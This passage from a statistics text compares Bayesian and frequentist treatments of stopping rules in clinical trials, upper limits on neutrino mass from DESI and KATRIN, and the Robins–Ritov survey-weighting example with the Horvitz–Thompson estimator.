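To find the bias, imagine that the second reading exists even when the trial stops. The average of both readings is unbiased. Stopping replaces it with x₁, which adds (x₁ − x₂)/2, but only when x₁ is above c. Since x₂ is independent of x₁ and averages θ, the bias is

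½ E[(x₁ − θ); x₁ > c] = ½ ∫ zφ(z) dz, from z = c − θ to infinity, = ½ φ(c − θ),

where φ is the standard normal density and the expectation counts only samples with x₁ above c. The last step works because zφ(z) is the derivative of −φ(z). The bias is greatest when the threshold equals the true value, at 0.399/2, or 0.20 of a reading's standard error. If they are two standard errors apart, it is only 0.03.

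This figure is the average of two larger errors. When c equals θ, half the trials stop, and their estimates are 0.80 too high on average. The other half continue, and their estimates average 0.40 too low, because a trial continues only after a low first reading. If we weight each trial by its number of readings, the errors cancel exactly for every c and θ. Pooling trials by size would therefore remove the bias in this example, as long as the pool includes the trials that continued.

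### What the prior has to get right

A Bayesian with a correct prior does not need to correct for the stopping rule. Suppose true effects vary across trials with mean 0 and variance 1, the analyst uses that distribution as the prior, and the threshold is 1. The posterior mean is then x₁/2 after one reading and (x₁ + x₂)/3 after two.

| | Share of trials | Average raw estimate | Average posterior mean | Average true effect |
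|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped after one reading | 24% | 1.83 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Continued to two | 76% | −0.43 | −0.29 | −0.29 |

The posterior means are right in both groups, although the raw estimates are badly off. The decision to stop depends only on the first reading, so it adds no information once we know that reading, and shrinkage has already corrected the error, as it did for the highest batting averages.

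Under a flat prior, the posterior mean equals the raw estimate, so it has the same bias, ½φ(c − θ). A Bayesian might correctly answer that a very wide proper prior gives almost the same estimates, and that these are still correct on average over true effects drawn from that prior. But this is only because such a prior puts most true effects far from the threshold, where there is little bias. With a prior standard deviation of 10, the average bias of the raw estimate is at most 0.02. Investigators set thresholds near the effects they consider plausible, and the bias is largest when the true effect is near the threshold.

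A prior that is merely too wide also leads to overestimates when trials stop early. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 but the analyst assumes 1, the trials that stop early have an average posterior mean of 0.81 and an average true effect of 0.32. The same prior would do less harm in a trial that always took two readings, because the second reading would help correct it.

### Medical trials stopped early

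Investigators often analyse a medical trial before it is complete, so that they can stop if the treatment is clearly working and offer it to everyone. They risk stopping at what *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit* calls a "random high".

Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 that had not, all addressing the same 63 questions. The relative risk (the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it) was on average 0.71 times as high in the stopped trials as in the others, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.77. If the other trials found that a drug cut the risk by 20 per cent, a typical stopped trial would have found a cut of about 43 per cent. For 39 of the 63 questions, the other trials combined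 showed no significant benefit.

The gap was large mainly in stopped trials with fewer than 500 outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks. Most stopped trials have far fewer. In an earlier review by Montori and colleagues, which *The orthopaedic trauma literature* summarises, 143 stopped trials had a median of 66 events and a median risk reduction of 47 per cent. Bassler and colleagues found a similar gap whether or not a trial had a formal stopping rule.

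In a published reply, Berry, Carlin and Connor argued that early stopping "does not lead to substantive bias" in estimates of treatment effects. Two of the three worked for a company that designs adaptive trials, in which investigators may change the plan as results come in. The two-stage example nevertheless supports part of their case. When the threshold equals the true effect, estimates from trials that stop and trials that continue differ by 1.20 on average, although the bias of the whole design is only 0.20. Comparing stopped trials with others can therefore make the design look much more biased than it is.

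But a doctor reading about a trial that stopped early needs to know how much such trials overstate the effect, and in the example they overstate it by 0.80. The 0.20 describes the design before anyone knows whether the trial will stop, much as the 50 per cent coverage described the submarine intervals before anyone had seen the bubbles. Both sides can be right, because they average over different sets of trials. In *Reflections on meta-analyses involving trials stopped early for benefit*, Bassler, Montori and colleagues (2013) stood by their conclusion and stressed that the overestimate may be large when events are few. But part of the measured gap may have other causes, since small trials with striking results are also more likely to be published.

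### When the threshold is itself a clue

Kristensen and Parner (2025), in *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation*, argue that the common Bayesian claim that a stopping rule never affects the posterior depends on an assumption about the prior. They simulated ten readings with a true mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. Investigator A always takes all ten. Investigator B takes five and stops if their average exceeds 1. The average is 0.77, so B takes the other five and has the same data as A.

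The average of all ten readings is 0.88. As a frequentist, B can correct for the low first half that made the trial continue, which raises the estimate to 1.2. If both investigators are Bayesians with the same normal prior for the effect, both get 0.89. Kristensen and Parner then treat the threshold as a second unknown, which people tend to set about 0.5 below the true effect. B's decision to continue now suggests a high threshold, which in turn suggests a large effect. B's estimate rises to 1.62, while A's stays at 0.89.

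They are right that a threshold can reflect what its author knew about the treatment. But their calculation averages over possible thresholds, even though B knows that the threshold was 1. With that value, the same prior gives an estimate of 1.48 for B, and for A too if A knows the threshold. The information comes from the choice of threshold, and the decision to continue adds nothing. The prior also implies that thresholds track true effects to within about 0.1, which is remarkably precise when the average of all ten readings has a standard error of 0.63. B's 1.62 is closer to the true mean of 2, but this is weak support because it comes from a single simulated data set.

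Kristensen and Parner also state that, for a stopping rule to drop safely out of the likelihood, the decision to continue must depend on the effect only through the recorded data. In their example of a violation, an experimenter runs every planned trial, finds the point at which the running success rate was highest, and discards everything after it. The record looks like that of someone who stopped early. With two planned trials, however, it shows a single failure only if both trials failed, so the correct likelihood is (1−θ)² and not 1−θ. A Bayesian who treats such a record as a case of early stopping will get the wrong posterior even with a perfect prior.

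## Upper limits on the neutrino mass

Neutrinos are so light that experiments have only set upper limits on their masses. In 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) team, which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, published two 95 per cent upper limits on the sum of the three neutrino masses, both calculated from the same data. The Bayesian limit was 0.064 electronvolts (eV) and the frequentist limit was 0.053 eV. Other experiments imply that the sum is at least 0.059 eV, which lies between the two limits.

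### A mass found by subtraction

That minimum comes from neutrino oscillations. Neutrinos change from one type to another as they travel, at a rate that depends on the differences between their squared masses. Elbers, Aviles and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints on Neutrino Physics from DESI DR2 BAO and DR1 Full Shape*, take these differences to be 0.0000749 and 0.00251 eV². If the lightest neutrino has no mass, the other two have masses of √0.0000749 = 0.0087 eV and √0.00251 = 0.0501 eV, which add up to 0.059 eV. Physicists call this arrangement, with two light neutrinos and one heavier one, the *normal ordering*. In the *inverted ordering*, two neutrinos are heavy and one is light, and the sum is at least 0.10 eV.

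Cosmologists estimate the sum of the neutrino masses from the neutrinos' gravity. In the early universe, neutrinos moved at almost the speed of light and behaved like radiation, but they later slowed down and began to count as matter. The cosmic microwave background, light that dates from about 400,000 years after the Big Bang, gives the density of all the other matter. It also fixes the length of a characteristic spacing between galaxies, which DESI measures and uses as a ruler to track the later expansion of the universe. That expansion depends on the total density of matter, including neutrinos, so the difference between the two densities gives the neutrinos' share.

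An estimate found by subtraction can be negative, as with the squared mean in the section on German tanks. Elbers and colleagues fixed the sum of the neutrino masses at a series of positive values, calculated how well the cosmological model could fit the data at each one, and drew a parabola through the results. The parabola corresponds to a normal curve centred at −0.036 eV with a standard deviation of 0.043 eV. The centre is less than one standard deviation below zero, so chance alone could explain the negative sign.

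### Several limits from one curve

This curve is enough to reproduce the published limits almost exactly.

| Method | 95% limit from the curve | Published limit |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided limit, ignoring the boundary | 0.035 eV | None |
| Feldman–Cousins, sum at least zero | 0.052 eV | 0.053 eV |
| Flat prior above zero | 0.064 eV | 0.064 eV |
| Flat prior above 0.059 eV | 0.102 eV | 0.105 eV |
| Flat prior above 0.10 eV | 0.134 eV | 0.135 eV |

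The top row is the ordinary confidence limit, −0.036 + 1.645 × 0.043 = 0.035 eV. A Bayesian with a flat prior above zero instead discards the part of the curve below zero and rescales the rest. Only 20 per cent of the area lies above zero, and the limit must have 5 per cent of that, or 1 per cent of the total area, above it. This puts the limit 2.32 standard deviations above the centre, at 0.064 eV. If the prior starts at 0.059 eV, only 1.4 per cent of the area is left, and the limit rises to 0.102 eV.

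Changing the prior's lower bound therefore moves the limit by 0.04 eV, far more than the 0.01 eV difference between the published Bayesian and frequentist results. A Bayesian who accepts the oscillation experiments must start the prior at 0.059 eV, which gives any smaller sum zero probability. The prior that starts at zero puts 93 per cent of the posterior probability below 0.059 eV. Its limit of 0.064 eV is useful for showing what the cosmological data imply without the oscillation results, but hardly any physicist could hold it as a belief.

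The higher limit of about 0.10 eV has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't show how badly the cosmological data fit with the minimum of 0.059 eV. If the true sum is at least that large, the chance of a curve centred as low as −0.036 eV is at most 1.4 per cent. George Box's check of a prior against the data would detect this conflict too. A limit from this prior should therefore come with a statement of how badly the data and the prior disagree.

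### How the Feldman–Cousins method works

The physicists Gary Feldman and Robert Cousins published their method in 1998 for measurements of a quantity with a physical boundary. Chebat, Yèche and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cosmological neutrino mass* how they applied it to the DESI data. The calculation starts with possible true values and works back to the measurement, which here is the centre of the curve.

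1. Choose a possible true sum, such as 0.040 eV. Measurements would then scatter around 0.040 eV with a standard deviation of 0.043 eV, and some would be negative.
2. Give every possible measurement a score. This is its probability density if the sum is 0.040 eV, divided by its density under the allowed sum that fits it best. For a positive measurement, the best allowed sum is the measurement itself. For a negative one, it is zero.
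3. Collect measurements in order of score, highest first, until their total probability is 95 per cent. For a sum of 0.040 eV, they run from −0.055 to 0.117 eV.
4. Do the same for every other possible sum. For 0.060 eV, the range is −0.026 to 0.142 eV.
5. Keep each sum whose range includes the actual measurement. The measurement of −0.036 eV is in the range for 0.040 eV but not in the range for 0.060 eV. The largest sum that survives is 0.052 eV, or 0.053 eV with unrounded inputs.

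The division in step 2 is what takes account of the boundary. A measurement of −0.036 eV is 1.8 standard deviations below a true sum of 0.040 eV, which looks like a poor fit. But every allowed sum fits it imperfectly, and even zero is 0.8 standard deviations away. Dividing by the density at zero raises the score from 0.21 to 0.30. Negative measurements move up the ranking, the ranges in step 3 stretch further down, and larger sums survive. (The formula that Chebat and colleagues print for measurements below the boundary divides by the wrong density, but their limits agree with the correct version.)

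The method also never rules out every possible value. For each measurement, the allowed sum that fits best gets the highest possible score, 1, so it is never excluded. By contrast, if the curve had been centred at −0.086 eV, the ordinary limit would have been −0.015 eV, and the analyst would have had to report that no sum was possible. Such a rule can still have 95 per cent coverage, just as the submarine rule with empty intervals had 50 per cent.

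Feldman–Cousins intervals also avoid the loss of coverage that comes from choosing the type of interval after seeing the data. Suppose a physicist reports an upper limit if the measurement is low and a two-sided interval if it is high. For many true values, the upper limit falls below the true value in 5 per cent of samples and the two-sided interval lies entirely above it in another 2.5 per cent, so the coverage is only 92.5 per cent. The Feldman–Cousins method switches between the two types automatically as the measurement rises, and its coverage is 95 per cent at every true value.

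The flat prior gives a more conservative upper limit by this standard. If the true sum is 0.060 eV, the Feldman–Cousins upper limit falls below it in 2.2 per cent of samples, while the limit from the flat prior above zero does so in 0.7 per cent. A frequentist could therefore accept the Bayesian limit as valid but call it needlessly loose.

### A lower measurement gives a tighter limit

The usual objection to the Feldman–Cousins method is that an experiment can get a tighter upper limit just because its measurement happened to fall further below zero. The next table compares three experiments with different measurements but the same standard deviation, 0.043 eV. The last column uses a simple rule that treats any negative measurement as zero and adds 1.645 standard deviations. All limits are in eV.

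| Measurement | Ignoring the boundary | Feldman–Cousins | Flat prior above zero | Negative treated as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.071 | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.071 |
| −0.036 | 0.035 | 0.052 | 0.064 | 0.071 |
| −0.086 | −0.015 | 0.027 | 0.045 | 0.071 |

An experiment whose estimate happens to be −0.086 eV can yield a Feldman–Cousins upper limit a third as large as that from an equally precise experiment whose estimate is zero. The Bayesian limit also falls as the estimate becomes more negative, but more slowly.

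When Chebat and colleagues added information about how galaxies cluster on all scales to an earlier set of DESI and microwave background data, the upper limit fell from 0.068 to 0.053 eV, but the standard deviation fell only from 0.055 to 0.053 eV. Most of the drop in the limit came from the centre of the curve, which moved from −0.046 to −0.063 eV. They say this shift "artificially pulled down" the limit. The newer DESI data give the same limit of 0.053 eV with a standard deviation of 0.043 eV, so they are clearly the better measurement, but the limits alone don't show this.

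If the model is right, a lower measurement is stronger evidence against a large sum, which weakens the objection. With a measurement of zero, the likelihood at a sum of zero is 2.6 times the likelihood at 0.059 eV. With −0.036 eV the ratio is 8, and with −0.086 eV it is 40. A method whose limit ignored this would discard information. But a very negative measurement is also a sign that the model or the estimated errors may be wrong, and in that case the tighter limit is the least trustworthy. Publishing the centre and standard deviation with every limit, as both DESI papers do, lets readers judge for themselves.

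### Two frequentist limits from KATRIN

Scientists at the KATRIN experiment in Karlsruhe, which measures neutrino mass in the laboratory, prefer a method without this property. They study tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that decays by emitting an electron and an antineutrino. The two share the energy of the decay, so if the antineutrino has mass, slightly less energy is available to the electron. The effect is largest for the most energetic electrons, close to 18,600 eV. Aker, Batzler and colleagues (2024), in *Direct neutrino-mass measurement based on 259 days of KATRIN data*, analysed 36 million counts in this part of the spectrum.

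The shape of the spectrum depends on the squared mass, so Aker and colleagues estimated the squared mass. Their estimate was −0.14 eV², with an uncertainty of 0.13 upwards and 0.15 downwards. A negative value means only that the spectrum differs slightly from the shape for a massless neutrino, in the direction opposite to the effect of a mass. From this estimate, they calculated two upper limits on the mass, both at 90 per cent confidence. The Feldman–Cousins limit is 0.31 eV. The limit from a method that Lokhov and Tkachov published in 2015 is 0.45 eV, about 45 per cent higher.

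The *Lokhov–Tkachov method* gives the same limit for every negative estimate, as does the rule in the last column of the table. This limit equals the experiment's *sensitivity*, the limit expected from an experiment of this precision if the true mass is zero. Aker and colleagues chose this limit as their main result because it does not shrink as the estimate becomes more negative.

KATRIN's forecast supports the choice of the Lokhov–Tkachov limit. The collaboration expects the full run of 1,000 days, with about five times as much data, to bring the sensitivity below 0.3 eV. The Feldman–Cousins limit from the first 259 days is already 0.31 eV, so quoting it would make a favourable fluctuation look like the result of years of extra measurement. The drawbacks are that, for small true masses, the Lokhov–Tkachov interval contains the true value more often than its stated 90 per cent, and that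 the limit does not depend on how negative the estimate was. Both methods satisfy the frequentist requirement of at least 90 per cent coverage, so that requirement gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

Bayesians would also disagree among themselves. If we treat the error as normal with a standard deviation of 0.13 eV², a flat prior for the squared mass above zero gives a 90 per cent limit of 0.38 eV. A flat prior for the mass itself gives 0.31 eV, because it puts more weight on small squared masses. The two theorists in the section on proportions disagreed in the same way.

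KATRIN's limits are not directly comparable with DESI's, because KATRIN measures a weighted average of the squared masses, while DESI measures the sum of the three masses. A KATRIN limit of 0.45 eV allows a sum of up to 1.35 eV, about twenty times the cosmological limit. But KATRIN's result, unlike DESI's, does not depend on a theory of how the universe expands.

### Maximising or averaging over the other unknowns

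For the main combination of data, the DESI analysis has 14 free parameters, including the sum of the masses, the density of matter, the expansion rate and several properties of the instruments. The two schools remove the other parameters, called nuisance parameters, in different ways to estimate the sum of the masses.

Frequentists commonly use a *profile likelihood*. For each possible sum of the neutrino masses, they adjust all the other parameters to give the best fit and record how good that fit is. Bayesians average the likelihood over the other parameters, weighted by the prior. The two resulting curves have the same shape if the likelihood is normal in all the parameters and the prior is flat, but they can differ otherwise.

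Suppose the model's best fit to the data is equally good for sums of 0.02 eV and 0.06 eV, but at 0.02 eV the model fits well over a range of expansion rates twice as wide. The profile likelihood is the same for both sums because it depends only on the best fit, but the Bayesian average is twice as high at 0.02 eV. Cosmologists call this a *volume effect* because the posterior is higher for values that fit well in a larger volume of the parameter space.

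A Bayesian can defend averaging over the expansion rate by arguing that a neutrino mass is less credible if it fits the data only for a narrow range of expansion rates, since that would require a coincidence. This defence is good if the prior for the expansion rate reflects actual information. If the prior is only a convention, then the volume it assigns to that range is also a convention. Replacing a flat prior for a nuisance parameter with a flat prior for its logarithm changes the volumes and hence the posterior. As Chebat and colleagues note, the profile likelihood does not depend on such choices of scale. However, always taking the best-fitting value of a nuisance parameter can lead to overconfidence, as it did for the laboratory that measured each object twice.

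For DESI's main result, averaging over the other parameters or profiling them hardly changes the limit. Elbers and colleagues averaged over them to get their published Bayesian limit of 0.0642 eV. Applying a flat prior above zero to the profile likelihood gives 0.0639 eV. The gap between the Bayesian limit of 0.064 eV and the frequentist limit of 0.053 eV therefore comes almost entirely from how each method treats the boundary at zero.

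The two schools can differ more if the model also allows *evolving dark energy*, meaning that the force behind the accelerating expansion can change over time. In that model the profile curve is centred at 0.024 eV and has a standard deviation of 0.078 eV. The Feldman–Cousins limit is 0.177 eV. A flat prior above zero, applied to the same curve, gives 0.170 eV, and the published Bayesian limit is 0.163 eV. The 0.007 eV difference between the last two limits may come from averaging over the dark energy parameters, though the parabola also fits less well in this model. The frequentist limit is now the looser one, so neither school is consistently stricter. Changing the model roughly tripled both limits, a far larger effect than that of the choice of school.

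A weakness of the Feldman–Cousins calculation here is that it needs the centre of the parabola, which lies at an impossible, negative sum of the masses. Elbers and colleagues could fit the model only at positive sums, so they had to extend the parabola below zero. A Bayesian limit whose prior allows only positive sums does not need this extension, because it uses the likelihood only at those sums.

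To explore sums below zero, Elbers and colleagues also built an artificial version of the model in which neutrinos can contribute negative energy. With a wide flat prior, the estimated sum was −0.101 eV, with an uncertainty of 0.047 upwards and 0.056 downwards. They explain that this is much lower than the parabola's −0.036 eV because the true curve is not exactly a parabola, so extending the parabola becomes less accurate further from the data. The conflict with the minimum of 0.059 eV is equivalent to 3.0 standard deviations, while two other measures of it give 2.7 and 4.0.

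They read the result as a sign of an undetected error in the data or of new physics, possibly unrelated to neutrinos, and not as evidence that neutrinos have negative mass. Much of the effect arises because DESI measures slightly shorter distances than the standard model with positive neutrino masses predicts from the microwave background. Allowing dark energy to evolve removes most of the conflict. The conflict also shrinks, to 1.7 standard deviations, if electrons in the early universe scattered considerably more of the microwave background than the Planck satellite's data indicate.

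### The limit reaches the minimum

By July 2026 the upper limit had fallen almost to the minimum set by oscillation experiments. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (Adame, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) added new microwave background data from ground-based telescopes and new measurements of the *Lyman-alpha forest*, the pattern that hydrogen gas leaves in the light of distant quasars. With a flat prior above zero, its 95 per cent upper limit on the sum of the masses is 0.0592 eV, while the minimum from oscillations is 0.0588 eV. The posterior therefore gives about 95 per cent probability to sums that the oscillation experiments rule out.

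The last digits of this limit depend on the choice of data. Without the new Lyman-alpha measurements, it would have been 0.0565 eV, below the minimum. Garcia-Quintero, Noriega and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmological implications of DESI DR2 BAO measurements*, combined DESI's earlier results with different selections of microwave background data and got limits from 0.061 to 0.077 eV. That range is wider than the gap between the Bayesian and frequentist limits of 2025. Allowing dark energy to evolve raises the July 2026 limit to 0.166 eV, or to 0.128 eV if the analysis also includes supernova distances.

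A limit this low seems to favour the normal ordering of the masses, since the inverted ordering needs a sum of at least 0.10 eV. In 2025, Elbers and colleagues gave both orderings an equal prior probability and found a posterior probability of 91 per cent for the normal one. Their prior was flat for the mass of the lightest neutrino, not for the sum. Raising the lightest mass by 0.001 eV raises the sum by about 0.001 eV when the lightest mass is close to zero, because the heavier masses barely change, but by 0.003 eV when all three masses are large and nearly equal. This prior therefore gives sums near the minimum up to three times the weight of much larger ones. It has little effect on the limit, which under the normal ordering is 0.101 eV with this prior and 0.105 eV with a flat prior for the sum above 0.059 eV.

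The profile likelihood also favored the normal ordering, for which the likelihood was about ten times higher when each ordering was evaluated at the smallest sum of the masses it allows. With the data of July 2026, the best-fit likelihoods of the two orderings differ by a factor of about 13, and Adame and colleagues report that the data exclude the inverted ordering at more than three standard deviations.

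They nevertheless warn against reading this as strong evidence for the normal ordering, because most of the posterior lies below the minimum sum for either ordering. On the 2025 curve, the minimum is 2.2 standard deviations above the centre for the normal ordering and 3.2 for the inverted. A likelihood ratio compares the two orderings but doesn't show that both fit poorly. The 91 per cent figure is conditional on one of them being right and on the standard cosmological model being correct. In a model with evolving dark energy, both minimums are within one standard deviation of the 2025 curve's centre, and the likelihood ratio drops from about ten to 1.4.

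## A survey with unequal chances of selection

The DESI analysis had 13 nuisance parameters, and averaging over them gave nearly the same result as using their best-fitting values. When a problem has more unknowns than observations, how we treat the nuisance parameters can determine the answer.

Suppose a survey asks a yes-or-no question in a population of 10,000 people, half of whom would say yes and half no. The organisers run a separate lottery for each person and set the odds from personal records, without knowing the answers. The records turn out to be so closely related to the answers that everyone who would say yes has a 0.9 chance of selection and everyone who would say no has a 0.1 chance. A typical sample therefore contains about 4,500 yes answers and 500 no answers. The share of yes answers is about 0.9 in the sample but 0.5 in the population.

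The organisers know every selection chance, so they can correct for this. Each person selected with chance 0.9 represents 1/0.9 = 1.11 people, and the 4,500 yes answers represent 4,500/0.9 = 5,000. The estimated share is 5,000/10,000, or 0.5. This is the *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952:

(1/N) Σ Yᵢ/πᵢ.

Here N is the size of the population, πᵢ is person i's chance of selection, Yᵢ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the sum covers the people in the sample. Person i enters the sum with probability πᵢ and then adds Yᵢ/πᵢ, so their average contribution over repeated lotteries is Yᵢ. The estimator is therefore unbiased no matter how the answers are related to the chances of selection. In this example, its standard error is only 0.002.

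In 1997, James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov argued that a Bayesian with a natural prior cannot make this correction.

### Why the known chances drop out

Let θ be the probability that a person with given records says yes, and π the known probability that the person is selected. The person is sampled and says yes with probability πθ, is sampled and says no with probability π(1−θ), and is not sampled with probability 1−π. The likelihood is the product of one such term for each person. Since π is known, the factors π and 1−π are constants, and they cancel when Bayes' theorem rescales the posterior, as the factor of four did for the two stopping rules. *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner* (2012) shows that only a factor of θ for each yes and 1−θ for each no remains. If the prior does not link θ to π, the posterior is the same whatever the selection chances were.

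One such prior treats everyone's θ as a draw from a single distribution with an unknown mean. The estimate of that mean from the sample is close to 0.9, and the Bayesian applies it to the 5,000 people outside the sample. The 95 per cent credible interval for the share of yes answers in the population runs from 0.894 to 0.906. Another prior treats each answer as a separate toss of a fair coin. Under this prior, nobody's answer affects the prediction for anyone else, so the Bayesian expects 2,500 yes answers from the people outside the sample and estimates the population share as (4,500 + 2,500)/10,000 = 0.70.

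*The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models* (Ritov, Bickel and colleagues, 2012) describes a survey of students' academic interests to show that such priors can be reasonable. The university sets the selection chances using everything it knows about the students, but a statistician wants to use the sample to estimate how many are firstborn. If the statistician chooses a prior and then learns the selection chances, the statistician seems to have no reason to change any belief about birth order.

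The example in *On Bayesian estimation of marginal structural models* (Robins, Hernán and Wasserman, 2014) is more surprising, because selection and outcome are clearly related. An epidemiologist studies 5,000 patients and deliberately includes more of those who seem likely to have a heart attack. A health insurer hires the world's leading heart expert to estimate the rate of heart attacks from the data. The expert expects high-risk patients to have had higher chances of selection, but the exact chances reflect only a non-expert's opinion, so learning them would not change the expert's view of anyone's risk. Robins and Ritov extend this to any Bayesian who has first questioned the epidemiologist thoroughly about the risks.

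That extension is hard to apply because the patients' records cover 300 risk factors, and no conversation could bring out everything the epidemiologist believes about their combinations. For most analysts, the list of selection chances would be the best available summary of those beliefs, and so a good reason to revise their own beliefs.

*On that example of Robins and Ritov* (2022) notes that the result of the lottery is ancillary. But conditioning on it does not help as it did in the submarine example, because the Horvitz–Thompson estimator is unbiased only on average over the lottery.

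### Why a larger sample may not help

With only two selection chances, any analyst who compared the groups would see that one always says yes and the other always says no. But if the organisers use detailed records to set the chances, almost everyone may have a different one. Robins and Wasserman suggest imagining 1,000 people with 100,000 recorded characteristics each. Even 30 yes-or-no characteristics have more than a billion combinations. If all are equally common, a sample of 10,000 will probably contain no two people with the same records, and a sample of a million will miss 99.9 per cent of the combinations.

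Ritov and colleagues construct a case in which the data are useless without the selection chances. Half the population has a selection chance of 3/4 and the other half has a chance of 1/4, with no visible pattern in who has which. The table compares two possible populations.

| | Everyone says yes with probability 5/8 | Probability of yes equals selection chance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people selected | 1/2 | 1/2 |
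| Share of yes answers in the sample | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| True share of yes answers | 5/8 | 1/2 |
| Average Horvitz–Thompson estimate | 5/8 | 1/2 |

In the second population, the probability that a randomly chosen person is in the sample and says yes is (3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4)/2 = 5/16. Half the population is selected, so the probability that a sampled person says yes is 5/8, the same as in the first population. As long as no two people in the sample have similar records, an analyst who does not have the selection chances cannot tell the populations apart. A Bayesian whose posterior does not depend on those chances must therefore be wrong about at least one of the two populations.

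Robins and Ritov proved that no estimator can be *uniformly consistent* in this problem unless it uses the selection chances. A consistent estimator approaches the truth as the sample grows, but the sample size it needs may depend on the population. With a uniformly consistent estimator, one sample size is large enough for every population the model allows. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) concludes that good frequentist performance here requires violating the likelihood principle, because a method that obeys the principle must give the same answer whether or not the chances are known.

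The Horvitz–Thompson estimator is uniformly consistent if the chances of selection are not too small. With 10,000 people and no chance below 0.1, Robins and Wasserman's formula gives an interval that extends 0.14 on either side of the estimate. The interval contains the true value at least 95 per cent of the time, whatever the set of answers.

Uniform consistency is a demanding standard. *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (2021) explains that the proof uses a different population for each sample size, whose irregularities become finer as the sample grows. If the answers depend smoothly on a few characteristics, a Bayesian who ignores the selection chances will get the right answer in a large sample, often more precisely than Horvitz–Thompson. Robins and Wasserman reply that this does not help when there are thousands of characteristics, because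 the prior would have to assume so much smoothness that it would cause a large bias.

### Linking answers to selection chances

A Bayesian can avoid the problem by allowing the answers to depend on the selection chances. In the original survey, suppose each group has its own unknown rate of yes answers, with a flat prior on each rate. The posterior means are 0.9998 for people with a selection chance of 0.9 and 0.002 for people with a selection chance of 0.1. The estimated share of yes answers in the whole population is 0.501. Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, shows that this approach is nearly equivalent to Horvitz–Thompson if there are only a few different selection chances.

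*In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior* (Linero, 2021) gives a Bayesian reason for including this link. The *selection bias* is the average answer among selected people minus the average in the population. It equals the covariance between answers and selection chances, divided by the average chance. In the survey, the covariance is 0.2 and the average chance is 0.5, so the bias is 0.4. This matches the difference between the average of 0.9 among selected people and the population average of 0.5.

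Suppose many characteristics influence both the answers and the selection chances, and the two sets of influences are unrelated under the prior. The covariance is then a sum of many positive and negative terms that nearly cancel. In Linero's main regression model, the prior standard deviation of the selection bias shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of characteristics, so going from 10 characteristics to 1,000 makes it ten times smaller. With many characteristics, a prior meant to express ignorance therefore amounts to a strong opinion that selection bias is small, even though recording more facts about people is no reason to think so.

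Linero's remedy is to predict each person's selection or treatment from the recorded characteristics and add that prediction, with a flat prior on its effect, to the model for the outcome. In simulations, Linero estimated a treatment's effect from 200 people with 1,000 characteristics each.

| Relation between outcome and treatment predictors | Coverage of 95% intervals, unlinked prior | Coverage, linked prior | Typical error, unlinked prior | Typical error, linked prior |
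|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 95% | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Moderate | 12% | 95% | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Strong | 0% | 96% | 0.96 | 0.11 |

The linked prior is slightly less accurate when there is no relation, but far more accurate when there is one. The survey has a similar trade-off. If half of each group would say yes, the standard error is 0.003 for the raw share and 0.015 for the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. But once the groups' rates of yes answers differ by about four percentage points, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate has the lower mean squared error.

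### Priors chosen for their performance

The economist Christopher Sims proposed other Bayesian solutions, which Robins and Wasserman describe in their reply. One replaces the data for each person in the sample with their answer divided by their chance of selection, and the data for everyone else with zero. The survey then consists of 4,500 values of 1.11 and 5,500 zeros, which average 0.5. A Bayesian who models these numbers directly gets nearly the Horvitz–Thompson estimate.

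Robins and Wasserman find it odd for a Bayesian to throw away the original data. But two years later, Robins and colleagues recommended the same kind of compromise, in which a Bayesian decision-maker sees only a chosen summary of the data that depends on the selection chances. So they can hardly object to Sims's method just because it discards data.

Another solution builds the weights into the prior. Ritov and colleagues use a prior in which the log-odds of a yes answer are τ/π, where τ is unknown. In a large sample, the Bayesian estimate of τ is almost the same as the maximum-likelihood estimate. Maximum likelihood chooses τ so that the fitted answers, each multiplied by 1/π, have the same total as the actual answers multiplied by the same weights. The estimated average is therefore close to the Horvitz–Thompson estimate.

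For our survey, this method gives τ = 0, and the fitted probability of a yes is one half in both groups. The overall estimate of 0.5 is correct, but the true rates are 100 per cent in one group and zero in the other. Ritov and colleagues warn that their prior works for the overall average but can fail, even in unlimited samples, for other questions, such as the average among people with high selection chances.

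Robins and Wasserman call the use of such priors "frequentist pursuit". They see nothing wrong with it, but ask why anyone who wants good frequentist properties would not use the frequentist estimator. Ritov adds that these priors do not represent beliefs. An honest Bayesian might suspect a weak link between people's answers and their chances of selection, but a weak link cannot justify the Horvitz–Thompson weights, which count a person with a selection chance of 0.1 nine times as heavily as a person with a chance of 0.9.

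This is a good objection to a prior worked out backwards from an estimator, but it is less convincing against Linero's prior, which starts from the belief that selection bias is possible and lets the data determine its size. Ritov's argument still applies when the bias is about as large as the standard error. A Bayesian who expects only a weak link between selection and outcome may then not fully correct for the bias. The remaining bias can make an interval's coverage inaccurate, but it is too small to turn a true share of 0.5 into an estimate of 0.9.

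Bayesians can also cite a theorem that, if a uniformly consistent estimator exists, the posterior from any prior converges to the truth for nearly all populations that are likely under the prior. Ritov answers that, with thousands of unknowns, a prior can rule out populations that nobody meant to exclude. Suppose the prior treats the 10,000 people's probabilities of saying yes as independent draws, spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the people are then divided into halves without looking at their answers, the prior implies that the halves' average probabilities differ by only about 0.006. In the survey, the averages of the two selection groups differ by 1, so the theorem does not guarantee that the posterior converges to the truth for such a population.

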